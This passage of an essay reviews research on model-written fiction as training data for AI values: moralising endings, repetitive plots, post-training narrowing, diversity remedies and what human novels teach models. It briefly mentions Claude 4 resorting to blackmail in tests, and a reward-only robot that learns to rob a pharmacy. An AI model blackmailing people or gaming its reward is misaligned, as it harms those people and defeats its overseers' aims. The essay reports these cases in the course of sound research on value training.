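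The edits barely changed the score because the remaining signs that a model wrote the stories are in the events and their order. If the first bakery ending were reworded, Tomas would still lose nothing by confessing. But the test measured only whether a classifier could still identify the stories, not how much moralising was left. For example, deleting the last two sentences of the bakery ending would remove the lesson entirely without changing the plot.

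### The habit in earlier models

Models were ending stories with lessons well before 2026. *Experimental narratives* (Beguš, 2024) compared 80 stories by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with 250 that crowdworkers wrote in 2019, before such models were widely available. Each story continued a short premise in which someone creates an artificial human and either the creator or another person falls in love with it.

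The models' stories nearly always ended with a moral, often a platitude such as "love knows no boundaries". In one, an inventor and her creation, Aria, defeat a blackmailer who wants to build an army of obedient androids. The last paragraph presents their love as a testament to connection and understanding. Only the human writers dealt with loneliness, obsession and violence, though many of their stories were badly organised.

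Human writers also moralised. One crowdworker wrote about an inventor who sells his android to a lonely man for $50 million, has the buyer killed, takes the android back and lives happily ever after. The story closes by advising readers not to trust the creator, because everyone can have a dark side. Counting stated morals would not show that the villain goes unpunished.

Beguš tested GPT-4 again in May 2024 and found more dialogue and more specific settings, but most of the earlier patterns remained. Stories from Llama 3, another company's model, were almost indistinguishable from GPT-4's. She bases these observations on her own reading and gives no percentage for stated morals, so her results can't show whether stated morals have become less common since. *StoryScope* shows that they were still common in stories by models from early 2026.

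### Trouble with selfish characters

A story about doing the right thing usually needs someone who is tempted not to. Models play such people less convincingly than they play good ones, according to Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*. They collected 800 characters from existing fiction, 200 at each of four moral levels, and gave models a description of the character and a scene to continue. Other models then looked for moments that didn't fit the character and rated each from 1 (minor) to 5 (severe):

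score = 5 − 0.5 × (sum of the ratings) − 0.1 × (highest rating) + 0.15 × (number of turns the character speaks)

For example, a character who speaks six times and has two lapses, rated 2 and 3, scores 5 − 2.5 − 0.3 + 0.9 = 3.1. The average scores fell as the characters got worse:

| Moral level | Average score |
|---|---|
| Moral paragons, such as Jean Valjean in *Les Misérables* | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good characters | 3.14 |
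| Egoists, who put their own interests first but may mean no harm | 2.71 |
| Villains | 2.62 |

The largest drop is between flawed characters and egoists. This matters more for moral texture than the trouble with outright villains, because ordinary selfishness is much more common than cruelty in both fiction and life. The slave hunters who pity Huck but keep their distance are egoists of this kind.

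When models wrote villains poorly, they often made them too obviously bad. In one scene, a manipulative queen tries to talk her way into a suspicious king's tower. Claude Opus 4.1 turned it into a shouting match with physical threats, while GLM-4.6 wrote a tense battle of wits. If a training story replaces deceit with shouting, its hero resists a temptation that nobody would fall for. A model trained on it might not recognise a polite, plausible request to do something wrong.

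But the models played flawed but good characters almost as faithfully as paragons, which counts against the critics. They seem able to play a character like Huck when given a description of him. *StoryScope*'s models wrote morally mixed protagonists less often than people did, but they chose how to present their heroes. The two studies suggest that models can write mixed characters but tend not to do so unprompted. This is tentative, because Yi and colleagues scored short role-played scenes for consistency with a list of traits, and a character can be consistent without being subtle.

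### Do newer models or better prompts help?

*CASPER in the Machine* (Brei, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared the protagonists of 200 human stories from Reddit with those of 4,400 stories by eight models. The models' protagonists were more often stereotypes and more often changed during the story. The models' stories also usually resolved every question about the protagonist, while most of the human stories left something open. Models with at least 14 billion parameters wrote much the same kinds of character as smaller ones, so making a model bigger doesn't seem to be enough to remove these differences. However, all eight models were fairly old, and the largest open one had 70 billion parameters, so the study can't rule out improvement in today's best models.

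Training a model to be agreeable may make it harder for the model to write selfish characters. In *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*, Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested a version of Olmo before and after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Its score for faithfulness to character descriptions fell from 13.4 to 7.0 for immoral characters and rose slightly, from 15.9 to 16.7, for moral ones. Anthropic had a base model write its first set of stories, which may have avoided some of this effect. But Jun and colleagues didn't test a base model, and immoral characters already scored lower before the preference training.

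The same team tried two remedies. Instructing a small model firmly to stay in character narrowed the gap, but mostly by making its moral characters worse. A change to how the model picks words worked better. At each step, the model scores every possible next word twice, once with the full description of the character and once with the immoral traits removed. It then uses this adjusted score:

adjusted score = full score + (full score − score without the immoral traits)

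The method further raises the probability of words that the immoral traits make more likely. With it, Mistral Small's faithfulness score for immoral characters rose from 15.8 to 24.4, while its score for moral ones fell by less than a point. The researchers classed every character as either moral or immoral, so their results don't show whether the method helps with characters who are both.

*AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) found that detailed prompts with invented author biographies made model-written stories more varied and more like human fiction, though differences in narrative register remained. It measured how similar the texts were overall but didn't measure their morals.

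Training on human fiction may change model-written stories even more. *Fabula* (2026), which describes a writing tool developed with authors, lists overly moralistic and predictable endings among writers' complaints about models. It also cites an experiment in which expert judges, who didn't know who had written each passage, found that models trained further on a particular author's works successfully imitated that author's style. This result weakens the case that model-written prose must be moralistic, although the passages were short and a model can imitate an author's style without sharing the author's moral judgement.

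### Stories written to teach

None of these studies examined stories written to train an AI's values. *StoryScope*'s prompts asked for a short story, whereas Anthropic wanted stories that show an AI behaving admirably. That aim makes morally mixed heroes less likely, so their share in Anthropic's stories may be well below 38%.

A developer who notices the problem can also write instructions against it, as Google DeepMind's team did when it screened out "propaganda". The team's documents may moralise less than the average model-written story, even though they are meant to teach more.

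Who does the explaining also matters. *StoryScope*'s 77% refers to narrators who comment on a theme from outside the characters' point of view. In Anthropic's chat experiments, the explanations that helped came from the assistant who faced the choice. If the critics object mainly to the narrator's lesson, developers could remove it and keep the character's reasons, which seem to be what makes the training work.

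Anyone with a collection of training stories could check it for these habits cheaply. Russell and colleagues spent about $1,600 to have Gemini answer their questions about all 61,608 stories. At that rate, checking Anthropic's 12,000 stories would cost a little over $300.

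## Why are model-written stories so alike, and can they be made more varied?

Model-written stories resemble one another more than human stories do, even when models from different companies write them. Most of the evidence suggests post-training is the cause. Developers can partly undo this by training on human fiction and rewarding variety, though it isn't clear how much variety stories need to teach values.

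A collection of model-written moral fiction could therefore lack texture, as the critics' third premise claims, even if every story in it passed a check for moralising. A story in which Tomas owns up about the till might include mixed motives and a painful consequence, but ten thousand versions of it would still show only one kind of mistake and one kind of consequence.

### Counting echoes

In a very short story by Franz Kafka, a man hurrying to the station asks a policeman the way, and the policeman tells him to give it up and turns his back. Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes in AI*, gave GPT-4 the story without its ending and had it write 100 endings. None resembled Kafka's. In 50, the policeman tells the man to take the second left, and 16 mention a bakery.

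Each of these endings seems reasonable alone, so a reader would notice the problem only after several. Counting repeated words would miss much of it, because a policeman can offer to walk someone to the station in many different phrasings. The team therefore devised a measure of repeated plot, the Sui Generis score (Latin for "of its own kind"):

1. Cut a story into segments of 30 or 50 words.
2. Show a model only the first segment and have it continue the story 20 times. Repeat this with the first two segments, the first three, and so on.
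3. For each segment, have GPT-4 judge whether something similar happens in each continuation that began before it, ignoring details such as names. The share of continuations that match is the echo rate.
4. Take the negative log of each echo rate, so that rarer events score higher, and average the results. Continuations that began earlier in the story count for more, because an event that a model produces with so little to go on is especially predictable.

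In symbols, with p(i, j) as the echo rate of segment i among continuations that began after segment j:

score of segment i = Σ 0.9^j × (−log p(i, j)) / Σ 0.9^j, summed over j = 1 to i − 1

Suppose Tomas confesses in the fourth segment of the bakery story. If 2 of the 20 continuations include a confession when the model is given one segment, 5 when it is given two and 10 when it is given three, the confession scores 1.52. If one continuation in 20 includes it each time, it scores 3.00. In one of the human stories, someone slips a note reading "DUCK!" under every door in an apartment building, and the last neighbour to emerge holds up one that reads "Goose". That ending scored 13.82, which corresponds to an echo rate of one in a million. The lowest rate above zero with 20 continuations is one in 20, so the ending must have matched none of them.

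The team scored Reddit stories and plot summaries of television episodes, along with versions that GPT-4 and Llama 3 wrote from the same prompts. The human versions scored significantly higher, by more than 6 points on average in the comparison with Llama 3. When GPT-4 supplied the continuations for Llama's stories, the scores rose by only 0.6 points on the television plots and 1.6 on the Reddit prompts, so the two models were producing largely the same plots even though they came from different companies.

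The score has a built-in bias because it compares every story with what models would write. A plot that thousands of people have used could score well if models rarely use it. The scores of segments in Llama's stories did have a correlation of 0.55 with people's ratings of how surprising the segments were. But a fair comparison of human and model stories also has to measure how much human stories resemble each other.

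### Which two stories are most alike?

D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, made that comparison with ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. They gave each model 44 prompts from a Reddit forum where amateurs write stories to a given premise. They paired human stories written to the same prompts and posted within 15 minutes of each other, so that neither writer was likely to have borrowed from the other. An annotator read one story and decided which of two others had the more similar narrative.

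People judged 100 of these sets, and the two annotators for each set agreed 86% of the time. When the first story came from a model, they matched it with another model's story rather than a human one in 91% of judgements. When the first story was by a human, they still chose the model's story over the other human one 73% of the time, though only 11 sets were of this kind. An automatic method, which agreed with people on 82% of judgements, covered all ten models and gave a similar result. It matched a human story with the other human story 31% of the time, when chance would give 50%.

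A typical story can be close to many human stories that have little in common with each other, so this result doesn't mean that models write more like people than people do. D K and Hatzel conclude that the leading models converge on such a typical story. When they compared human stories only with those of a much smaller model, an automatic judge chose the human match half the time. The smaller model's stories were also similar to each other, but they weren't close to the human average.

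### A festival in every village

For *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) asked GPT-4o mini, a cheap OpenAI model, for 50 stories for each of 236 countries, 11,800 in total. In most of the American stories, a woman returns to her small home town after stressful years in the city. She learns that a developer wants to pull down the old buildings, or that people are leaving. She organises a community event that revives the town, and then decides to stay.

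In the forest, the Norwegian heroine meets spirits who warn her that people and nature are out of balance, but she too saves the village by bringing everyone together. In one Ghanaian story, young people absorbed in their phones have forgotten the old dances, so the protagonist organises a festival and teaches them the dances. Some of the Indian protagonists want to leave their village to get an education, and many of these come back.

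The study used one model and one prompt, and asking for a "Ghanaian story" may invite a story about heritage, though a story about Ghana could also concern a strike, a divorce or a disputed will. Romance is almost absent from the collection, and the stories tone down real conflicts. *Creative Convergence or Imitation?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes similarly repetitive plots in model-written Chinese web fiction, a genre with very different conventions.

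The shared plot matters more for moral content than shared names or scenery would. If a festival can reconcile everyone, nobody has to choose between two people who both have a claim on them, and the heroine gives up only a job she disliked. Changing the country 236 times changed the landscape but not this plot.

### What post-training does to a story

In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) looked for the point in training at which stories become alike. They used four versions of a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model: the base model, and the model after each of three stages of post-training (training on example responses, preference training and reinforcement learning). Each version continued the same human stories from four points, and the researchers compared the continuations with what the author wrote. They used 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker*, 230 from writing workshops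 and 100 from StoryStar, a free self-publishing site.

They measured three things. For thematic rhythm, they turned each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and recorded how far the text moves from one sentence to the next. They divided the standard deviation of these jumps by their average. The result is high when a writer dwells on a subject and then leaves it abruptly, and low when every step is about the same size. For emotion, a classifier labelled each sentence. For style, they compared how much the stories differed from one another with how much the human ones did. The figures for the *New Yorker* stories were:

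| | Human | Base model | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of thematic jumps | 0.105 | 0.096 | 0.081 |
| Sentences expressing conflict | 20% | 47% | 7.5% |
| Sentences expressing surprise or curiosity | 21% | 33% | 13% |
| Neutral sentences | 29% | 13% | 45% |
| Variation in style between stories (human = 1) | 1 | 6.03 | 0.52 |
| Distance from human style | 0 | 0.25 | 0.52 |

The model's thematic rhythm grew steadily more even up to the end of preference training, when it was 22% less uneven than in human writing. Its average jump between subjects was slightly longer than the human one, so it wasn't moving through them more slowly. Most of the loss of stylistic variety came with the first stage of post-training, but that drop is hard to interpret because the researchers also changed the prompt. They gave the base model only the start of the story, while later versions got a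 chat instruction to continue it. The prompt format stayed the same during preference training, which cut stylistic variation from 84% to 49% of the human level.

Conflict, surprise and curiosity together fell from 41% of sentences in the human versions of the *New Yorker* stories to about 20% in the finished model's, a drop of 21 percentage points. The drop was only about 7 points for the workshop stories and 6 for StoryStar, which were calmer to begin with. The finished model wrote in much the same style whichever source it was continuing, closer to the workshop and StoryStar stories than to *The New Yorker*. A developer who has a model continue or rewrite stories therefore risks losing the most from literary fiction.

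The emotional figures reflect less badly on post-training than the paper suggests. Li and colleagues write that the finished model ended up further from human stories than the base model was, but in their data the base model had 27 points more conflict than human stories and the finished one had 12.5 points less. In the three other model families they tested, conflict, surprise and curiosity together made up between 33% and 39% of the *New Yorker* continuations after post-training, much nearer the human 41% than the base models had been. In those families, post-training seems to have toned down melodrama. However, it also made their thematic rhythm more even, so that finding holds more generally than the emotional one.

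### Why Elias keeps the lighthouse

The narrowing may come partly from the preferences of the people who rate answers for preference training. In 2025 Jiayi Zhang and colleagues argued that raters prefer familiar text. According to the summary in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), raters tend to favour the answer to which a base model assigns a higher probability, even when two answers are equally correct. A program that learned the raters' preferences perfectly would learn this bias too.

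A small bias can have a large effect. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give the standard formula for the model that reward-based training aims at:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(β × reward)

β sets how strongly training favors high-reward outputs. Suppose raters add a familiarity bonus to the reward, equal to a × log(old probability). The formula then raises each old probability to the power 1 + aβ. Take three equally good plots that a model originally uses 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. If aβ is 4, the model will use them 92%, 7% and 1% of the time after training.

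The familiarity bonus explains why a common plot becomes more common, but not why that particular plot was common to begin with. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) gave four small current models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, requests such as "Write a story" and collected 20,000 stories. At least one of eleven words, including "Elias", "Mara", "lighthouse" and "clockmaker", appeared in 88.3% of the stories, and half had a lighthouse. "Elias" appeared about 900 times as often as in contemporary published novels, so the models can't simply be repeating what human novelists write.

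Olmo's training data is public, so the researchers could search it for the source. The eleven words were rare in its pretraining text. About 4% of the stories in its post-training data (3,053 of 78,958) contained at least one of them. The share was 3.0% in the example responses, 8.0% in the preference data and 10.9% in the data for reinforcement learning. Several of these datasets have names that mention other companies' models, R1 and QwQ, so habits may be passing from one model to the next through training data.

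But 4% of the stories can't by itself account for 88%, so Hamilton and Mimno reject the idea that models copy whatever is most common in their data. They speculate that post-training steers models away from copyrighted characters and sexual content, which are frequent in the other stories, and that this leaves lighthouse keepers as a safe choice. Elkins likewise hypothesizes that safety training may discourage conflict and transgression. If these explanations are right, the problem is particularly serious for moral fiction, which needs characters who do things that a cautious assistant would avoid describing.

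### Turning up the temperature

The simplest remedy is to raise the temperature, a setting that makes a model choose less likely words more often. This adds little variety to the output of models that have been through preference training. D K and Hatzel tried temperatures from 0.2 to 1.0 on three versions of a small Olmo model. The output of the version trained only on example responses became noticeably more varied, but that of the two later versions hardly changed.

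*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) suggests why model-written stories are so alike. It tested models on prompts where they should have picked each of several options equally often, and they gave the same option more than 94% of the time. On some prompts, the top option's score was more than 14 above its rival's. The odds in favour of the top option are exp(gap ÷ temperature), so a gap of 14 means about 1.2 million to one at temperature 1. Doubling the temperature lowers the odds to about 1,100 to one, so the model would still almost never choose the rival. Choosing a hero's name or a setting is a similar sort of decision, though these prompts didn't ask for stories.

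Telling a model what to avoid also has limited effect. D K and Hatzel had models take turns writing stories from the same prompt. They gave each model all the earlier stories, including those by other models, and told it to make its own as different as possible. The stories still resembled each other far more than they resembled human ones.

When a model's most common character names are banned, it repeats other names instead. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) found this in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, which compared eight ways of controlling names, using 20 models and 44,782 stories. The replacements were more often invented names that nobody has in real life. Anthropic's ban on names such as Chen and Sarah may have had the same result.

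Keeping count of the names already used worked much better. The model wrote each story with blanks for the names, then proposed five sets of names and estimated how well each would fit. A program chose among them, marking down names the model had often used before. The chance that two randomly chosen characters shared a name fell from 7.3% to 0.4%, which is equivalent to going from about 14 equally common names to 250. The lesson for developers is that variety is a property of the whole collection, so something has to keep track of the collection while the model writes it. Mozo Quesada and colleagues leave open whether the approach would work for anything beyond names. Counting endings, or what the hero gives up, would require another model to recognise when two of them are the same.

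### Borrowing variety from people

A developer could avoid the effects of post-training by having a base model write the stories, as Anthropic did for its first set. The base model in *Narrative Flattening* varied its style six times as much as the human authors did, but it was also much more melodramatic. D K and Hatzel had to leave a base model out of their study because its stories were incoherent and ran over the word limit. That model had only 7 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better. Even so, a developer who uses a base model will probably have to discard many of its stories, and the filter used to choose among them may favor familiar ones.

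Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026), in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, made a model's stories more varied, but fewer were complete. They trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 18 million tokens of human novels and stories, then added back 60% of the changes that post-training had made to the original model's weights. They measured how much ten stories for the same prompt differed in meaning. The ordinary chat model's stories varied 42% as much as the human stories, and the new model's varied 59% as much. However, only 11% of the new model's stories were complete, compared with 73% of the chat model's.

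Reinforcement learning then fixed this. The researchers rewarded each story for being complete and following the prompt and, if it did well enough, for differing from the other nine in genre, tone, style and names. Variation rose to 76% of the human level, and 98.5% of the stories were complete. Applying the same rewards to the ordinary chat model, without the human fiction, brought variation to only 56%. So human fiction seems to widen the range of stories a model can write, and the rewards train it to use that range. The models were small and old, and the rewards did not depend on moral content. A developer could reward differences in the kind of dilemma and in what a character loses by acting well, instead of genre and tone, though nobody knows how reliably a model could judge those.

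Borrowing human plots is another option. A good premise helps, since Xu and colleagues found that prompts that led people to write more distinctive stories tended to do the same for GPT-4 and Llama 3. But a premise isn't enough, since the models in *StoryScope* started from human premises and still wrote less varied stories. A beat-by-beat outline, like those Aaron used for his retold novels, fixes more of the events and leaves the model less room to add its usual ones, such as a festival that brings everyone together. The model may still treat those events in similar ways. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) divided the work into planning, writing, reviewing and revising, and gave a person one of these jobs and AI the rest. The choice of job involved a trade-off between the stories' creativity and their variety, so adding a human plan won't necessarily improve them.

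Models can also learn from individual authors. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), expert writers and models imitated 50 award-winning authors in passages of up to 450 words. Judges trained in creative writing compared the passages without knowing who had written them. After ChatGPT had trained on an author's complete works, the judges preferred its passages to the experts'. The odds ratios were 8.16 for faithfulness to the author's style and 1.87 for quality (1 would mean no preference). AI detectors flagged 3% of these passages, compared with 97% when the models had only examples in their prompts. But stories by a model trained on one author might still resemble one another, so a developer might need many such models to get a varied collection.

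A human story can also serve as a target during reinforcement learning. In the usual method, a model writes several stories for one prompt, a judge scores them, and training makes stories that beat the group's average more likely. *POLARIS* (Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues, 2026) adds a human story to each group and gives it a high reward. Suppose the model's three stories score 5, 6 and 7, and the human story scores 10. The average is now 7, so training no longer reinforces the model's best attempt and pushes the model towards the human story instead. *POLARIS* reports that readers preferred stories from the resulting 9-billion-parameter model to those from the model it started from, and rated them about equal to those from a model three times its size. These results concern quality rather than variety. Each prompt has its own human story, which might encourage variety, but a judge that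 scores every story by the same criteria might discourage it.

Post-training doesn't have to make a model repetitive. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that some models start out more varied than the text they should match, and that training on examples can correct either too little or too much variety. The sameness of today's model-written stories therefore probably reflects choices about data and rewards, which developers could change.

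### Does sameness harm value training?

Even so, one could argue that the stories are for a model to learn from, not for people to enjoy. Hyperstition's team favoured repetition, as did Brazilek and Tidmarsh. Some repetition is justified, because stories meant to teach a persona have to show the same values in many situations.

Variety is useful because a model can learn which details don't matter only if those details change. If every honest AI in a collection looks after a lighthouse, the collection gives no evidence that honesty also applies to other jobs, such as accounting. Irrelevant details can affect what a model learns, as the university sweatshirts in *Story Imprinting* showed. A repeated outcome is more worrying than a repeated setting. If characters are always thanked for their honesty, a model has no evidence about what a good character does when honesty will be punished, as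 in the blackmail test, where the AI that behaves well is wiped.

The two arguments are compatible if developers repeat the hero's values across stories and vary everything else, including what the hero loses by acting on them. A collection with a thousand different names but the same happy ending repeats something that should vary, and banning names won't make the endings more varied.

A model's values can also be too uniform for some purposes. Dierking and colleagues trained three models on everyday questions with two reasonable answers, such as one that favours personal freedom and one that favours the group, and always rewarded the same side. The models soon took that side by default, even on subjects the training hadn't covered. With more training, they also got worse at arguing for the other side when told to, mainly because they could no longer recognise which answer belonged to it.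 Further training on recognition alone restored much of that ability with little change to the default.

An assistant with this weakness would be a poor adviser to someone torn between a sick parent and a job abroad, because it might not see the reasons for one of the choices. But the training consisted of multiple-choice questions, each with a single rewarded answer, which made it far more one-sided than a typical story, where other characters can argue the opposing case. It is uncertain whether thousands of stories with the same resolution would have a similar effect, but if they did, the recognition result suggests it would be easy to repair.

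Value stories may also be less alike than the studies of sameness imply. Hamilton and Mimno gave almost no instructions about what to write, while Anthropic's pipeline asked for many types of document. But Rettberg and Wigers varied the country and got the same plot. Varied prompts therefore don't guarantee varied stories, and developers would have to measure how varied theirs are. The Sui Generis score cost about $7 for a 500-word story in 2025, and the number of model calls it needs grows roughly with the square of the story's length. D K and Hatzel's automatic method is cheaper for a large collection, because it summarises each story's themes, events and outcome once and then compares the summaries.

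### Training on model text again and again

If each model is trained on stories written by the one before, the stories could become more alike with each generation. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models first lose the rarer parts of the original data and eventually produce text with little variety, which they called model collapse. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year that collapse depends on discarding the human data. When they kept the original data and added each generation's output to it, the models did not collapse.

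The reply fits value training fairly well, since stories like Anthropic's are a tiny addition to a vast amount of mostly human text. But developers also select what they add. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) used simple statistical distributions to test a filter that kept the samples closest to a biased reference. When all the old data was kept, one distribution preserved its spread almost fully without the filter, but with the filter its spread fell from about 2.0 to 0.24. In another test, the filter made the rarest group of samples even rarer, and when new data replaced the old, the group vanished or nearly did.

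Stories are much more complicated than these distributions, so the numbers don't carry over, but the mechanism could. If a model that screens stories for quality rates familiar writing higher, as the raters did, it would tend to reject the version in which the policeman says "Give it up!" and keep the one in which he recommends the second left.

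## What has human fiction been shown to teach language models?

Training on novels has made language models better at predicting how people talk and what they intend, but nobody has shown that more human fiction makes a model behave better. The critics' fourth premise implies that it would, at least compared with stories that lack moral texture. In the closest experiment, training a model on moral dilemmas from four great novels made it more decisive but didn't improve its moral judgement.

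### Models have already read the novels

Meta trained its Llama models on Books3, the collection that *StoryScope* also drew on. Elkins cites an estimate that about 60,000 of the collection's books are fiction. At roughly 130,000 tokens each, they would total about 8 billion tokens. OpenAI gave books extra weight when it trained GPT-3, drawing 8% of the training text from each of two undisclosed book collections, although both were far smaller than its web data.

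The practical question is therefore what models would gain from adding more novels, giving the existing ones more weight, or training on them at a later stage. A thousand extra novels would contain about 130 million tokens, over four times as many as Anthropic's stories about psychologically healthy AIs, but would increase the amount of fiction in Llama's training data by less than 2%.

Pretraining on books isn't enough to prevent misconduct. Anthropic trained its models on books, and Claude 4 still resorted to blackmail in tests. The books may have made it behave better, but testing this would require comparing it with a large model trained without them.

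Models also learn basic moral distinctions before any value training. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) examined the internal representations of seven base models for the five concerns that underlie moral judgement in one psychological theory, such as care, fairness and loyalty. Every model represented all five, each in its own way. Post-training changed these representations but didn't create them. The study didn't separate novels from other text, so the models may have learned the distinctions from news or forums. To add to this, extra fiction would have to teach finer distinctions, such as when loyalty has become cowardice.

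### Wikipedia with and without novels

In *Generative AI & Fictionality*, Roland and So (2026) measured what novels add to a small model. They ask how the effects of fiction differ from those of newspapers, Reddit and Wikipedia, but their experiment compares fiction only with Wikipedia. They trained two copies of BERT, which learns by filling in missing words, on 2 billion words each. One was trained only on Wikipedia, and the other on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia and 500 million words of novels. Since both copies learned ordinary English from Wikipedia, most of the difference between them should come from the novels.

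On unseen Wikipedia articles, the copy trained on novels correctly predicted 63% of the missing words, compared with 65% for the copy trained only on Wikipedia. But training on novels improved its predictions for about two dozen words, many of them pronouns such as "she" and "them". Others included "know", "want", "could" and "would". On unseen novels, it correctly predicted 66% of the words, compared with 54% for the Wikipedia-only copy.

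The two copies also generated very different sentences. The Wikipedia copy wrote about elections, birds' nests and chart positions. About half of the other copy's sentences contained dialogue, and another quarter described what characters did or thought. In one sentence, a speaker reports that "our man died", and another speaker interrupts to check. Roland and So read this exchange as a character revising a belief.

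For each of 50 authors, they then picked the passage from unseen novels where training on fiction had helped prediction most. Every passage had more than one character, and nearly all came at a turning point in the story. In one romance, Mia is in a hospital bed after a car accident and tells Sean to go and rest. He clenches his jaw, then says he will be back with dinner. To predict such a scene, a model has to connect a gesture with an intention, as a reader does when Jim lays his coat in the canoe. The romance makes this much easier, because its narrator explains that the clenched jaw was "a telltale sign he wanted to argue".

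The experiment supports the idea that novels teach a model about people, but gives little support to the critics' case for literature. The novels came from Smashwords, a self-publishing site, and were mostly in popular genres such as romance and fantasy. Film scripts or letters might teach a model just as much about pronouns and intentions. Roland and So also did not test conduct, which would be hard to do with a model that only fills in blanks. They suggest that the model learned something less welcome as well. Nearly all of the top passages include both a man and a woman, and Roland and So read the scenes as being about how men and women exert power over each other.

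### What fiction might offer

Elkins makes a broader case for fiction as training data, arguing that novels follow a feeling through to an act and its social consequences, while many other texts report only the outcome. Novels also show people changing their minds. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Elizabeth thinks Darcy is arrogant and trusts the charming Wickham, until a letter makes her reconsider both men. A long novel can follow dozens of people who each know only part of what is happening, and its characters often don't say what they mean. Other writing has some of these patterns too, since scientific papers record corrected errors and diplomats write in hints, but Elkins thinks fiction has them in a more concentrated form.

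Elkins bases these claims on her reading of novels and hasn't tested them in a training experiment. Her indirect evidence is that developers took legal risks to get books. In messages disclosed in a lawsuit, Meta staff described books as "actually more important than web data", and the company used a pirate library despite an internal warning of "medium-high legal risk". This shows that Meta valued books, but about two-thirds of the Books3 collection is nonfiction, and Elkins acknowledges that the record doesn't show whether fiction itself improved performance. Books3 also includes erotica and Dungeons & Dragons novels alongside Nobel Prize winners, so literary merit can't have been the main criterion.

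The measurements she cites mostly concern what models do badly. In one test on novels, none of seven leading models performed consistently beyond 64,000 tokens when asked about plot, setting and the passage of time. Such results suggest that novels contain patterns models haven't fully learned, but don't show that learning them would make a model behave better.

Elkins worries that a model that understood how stories move people could use that skill to manipulate them. Someone who has learned from Austen how vanity distorts judgement can use that knowledge to advise a friend or to flatter a victim. Even if fiction teaches a model moral perception, something else in its training has to determine how the model uses it.

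### Rewarding robots for following a plot

Researchers tried to teach machines values with stories well before chatbots. Riedl (2016), in *Computational Narrative Intelligence*, called the aim "machine enculturation". That year he and Brent Harrison presented a system called Quixote. In R&D World's *Reading Robots May Learn Society's Ways*, they say they used stories because stories encode shared knowledge, social protocols, and "examples of proper and improper behavior".

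Georgia Tech's *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016) gives the example of a robot that has to collect a prescription as fast as possible. If the robot is rewarded only for speed, it will learn to rob the pharmacy. The paper's method, Quixote, also rewards the robot for acting like the protagonist of a story about the errand, who waits in line and pays.

Harrison and Riedl (2016), in *Learning From Stories*, paid online workers to describe a bank robbery in simple language, so the stories weren't literature. Their system, Quixote, grouped similar sentences into events and arranged the events into a tree of possible plots. It then rewarded a simulated robber, John, for each action that took him to the next event. When the researchers rewarded John only for leaving with the money, he walked in, opened the till and left without dealing with anybody. In every story,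 he interacted with the teller or the police, so the plot-based reward pushed him towards a robbery that people would recognise.

Quixote therefore taught an agent what people expect to happen, which is honest behavior in a pharmacy but criminal behavior in a bank robbery. The Christian Science Monitor's *Worried about amoral robots* raised a related problem, that heroes sometimes do right by breaking the rules. For example, an agent rewarded for following typical plots from slave-owning Missouri would have handed over Jim, the man escaping slavery in *Huckleberry Finn*.

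### Goofus and Gallant

In *Learning Norms from Stories*, Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues (2019) trained models to judge whether a sentence described acceptable behaviour. They wanted to use stories that people had written for other people, but most of these don't label good and bad behaviour because writers usually assume that readers already know the norms. The researchers therefore chose *Goofus & Gallant*, a children's comic strip in which Gallant always behaves properly and Goofus never does. They replaced the boys' names with pronouns in the training data.

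After training on half of the 1,387 sentences, BERT judged 91% of the rest correctly. It scored 61% without this training, and human raters scored 82%. Some of what it learned carried over to other fiction. It correctly judged 74% of plot events from *Plotto*, a 1928 handbook for writers, and 65% of events from science-fiction summaries. After some training on those sources as well, it scored 84% on *Plotto* and 87% on the summaries.

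This is early evidence that human stories can teach a model norms, but the comic is as didactic as the tale of the cherry tree. The researchers chose it because it is didactic, which is what the critics dislike about model-written stories. Judging a sentence is also much easier than behaving well, so a model that condemns forgery in *Plotto* might still commit forgery.

A follow-up suggests that even a didactic comic is hard to reduce to principles. In *Machine Learning Approaches for Principle Prediction in Naturally Occurring Stories*, Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2022) tested whether models and people could identify which of 13 principles, such as humility or patience, a panel illustrated. The better model picked the expected principle 32% of the time, and people picked it 14% of the time. People can apparently see that Goofus is behaving badly without agreeing on why, as the idea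 of tacit moral knowledge would predict. But the test's design may partly explain their low score, because some of the principles overlapped, such as respect and politeness, and people judged only 13 panels, from written descriptions.

### Dilemmas from four novels

De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, used great novels to train a modern model. They wanted to improve its moral judgement by rewarding it for good arguments, and they needed dilemmas for it to argue about. Their procedure at Google DeepMind ran as follows:

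1. A model extracted 185 dilemmas, 88 from Hugo's *Les Misérables*, 39 from Austen's *Pride and Prejudice*, 33 from Melville's *Moby-Dick* and 25 from Dostoevsky's *Crime and Punishment*.
2. The model also wrote each dilemma in formal logic, as a situation and two duties. A program checked that a character could fulfil either duty but not both, and 156 dilemmas passed.
3. The researchers paired each of these with five ethical theories, such as utilitarianism and virtue ethics, which gave 780 prompts.
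4. A small version of Google's Gemma 4 wrote eight arguments for each prompt and compared every pair in both orders. Training then made the arguments it preferred more likely.

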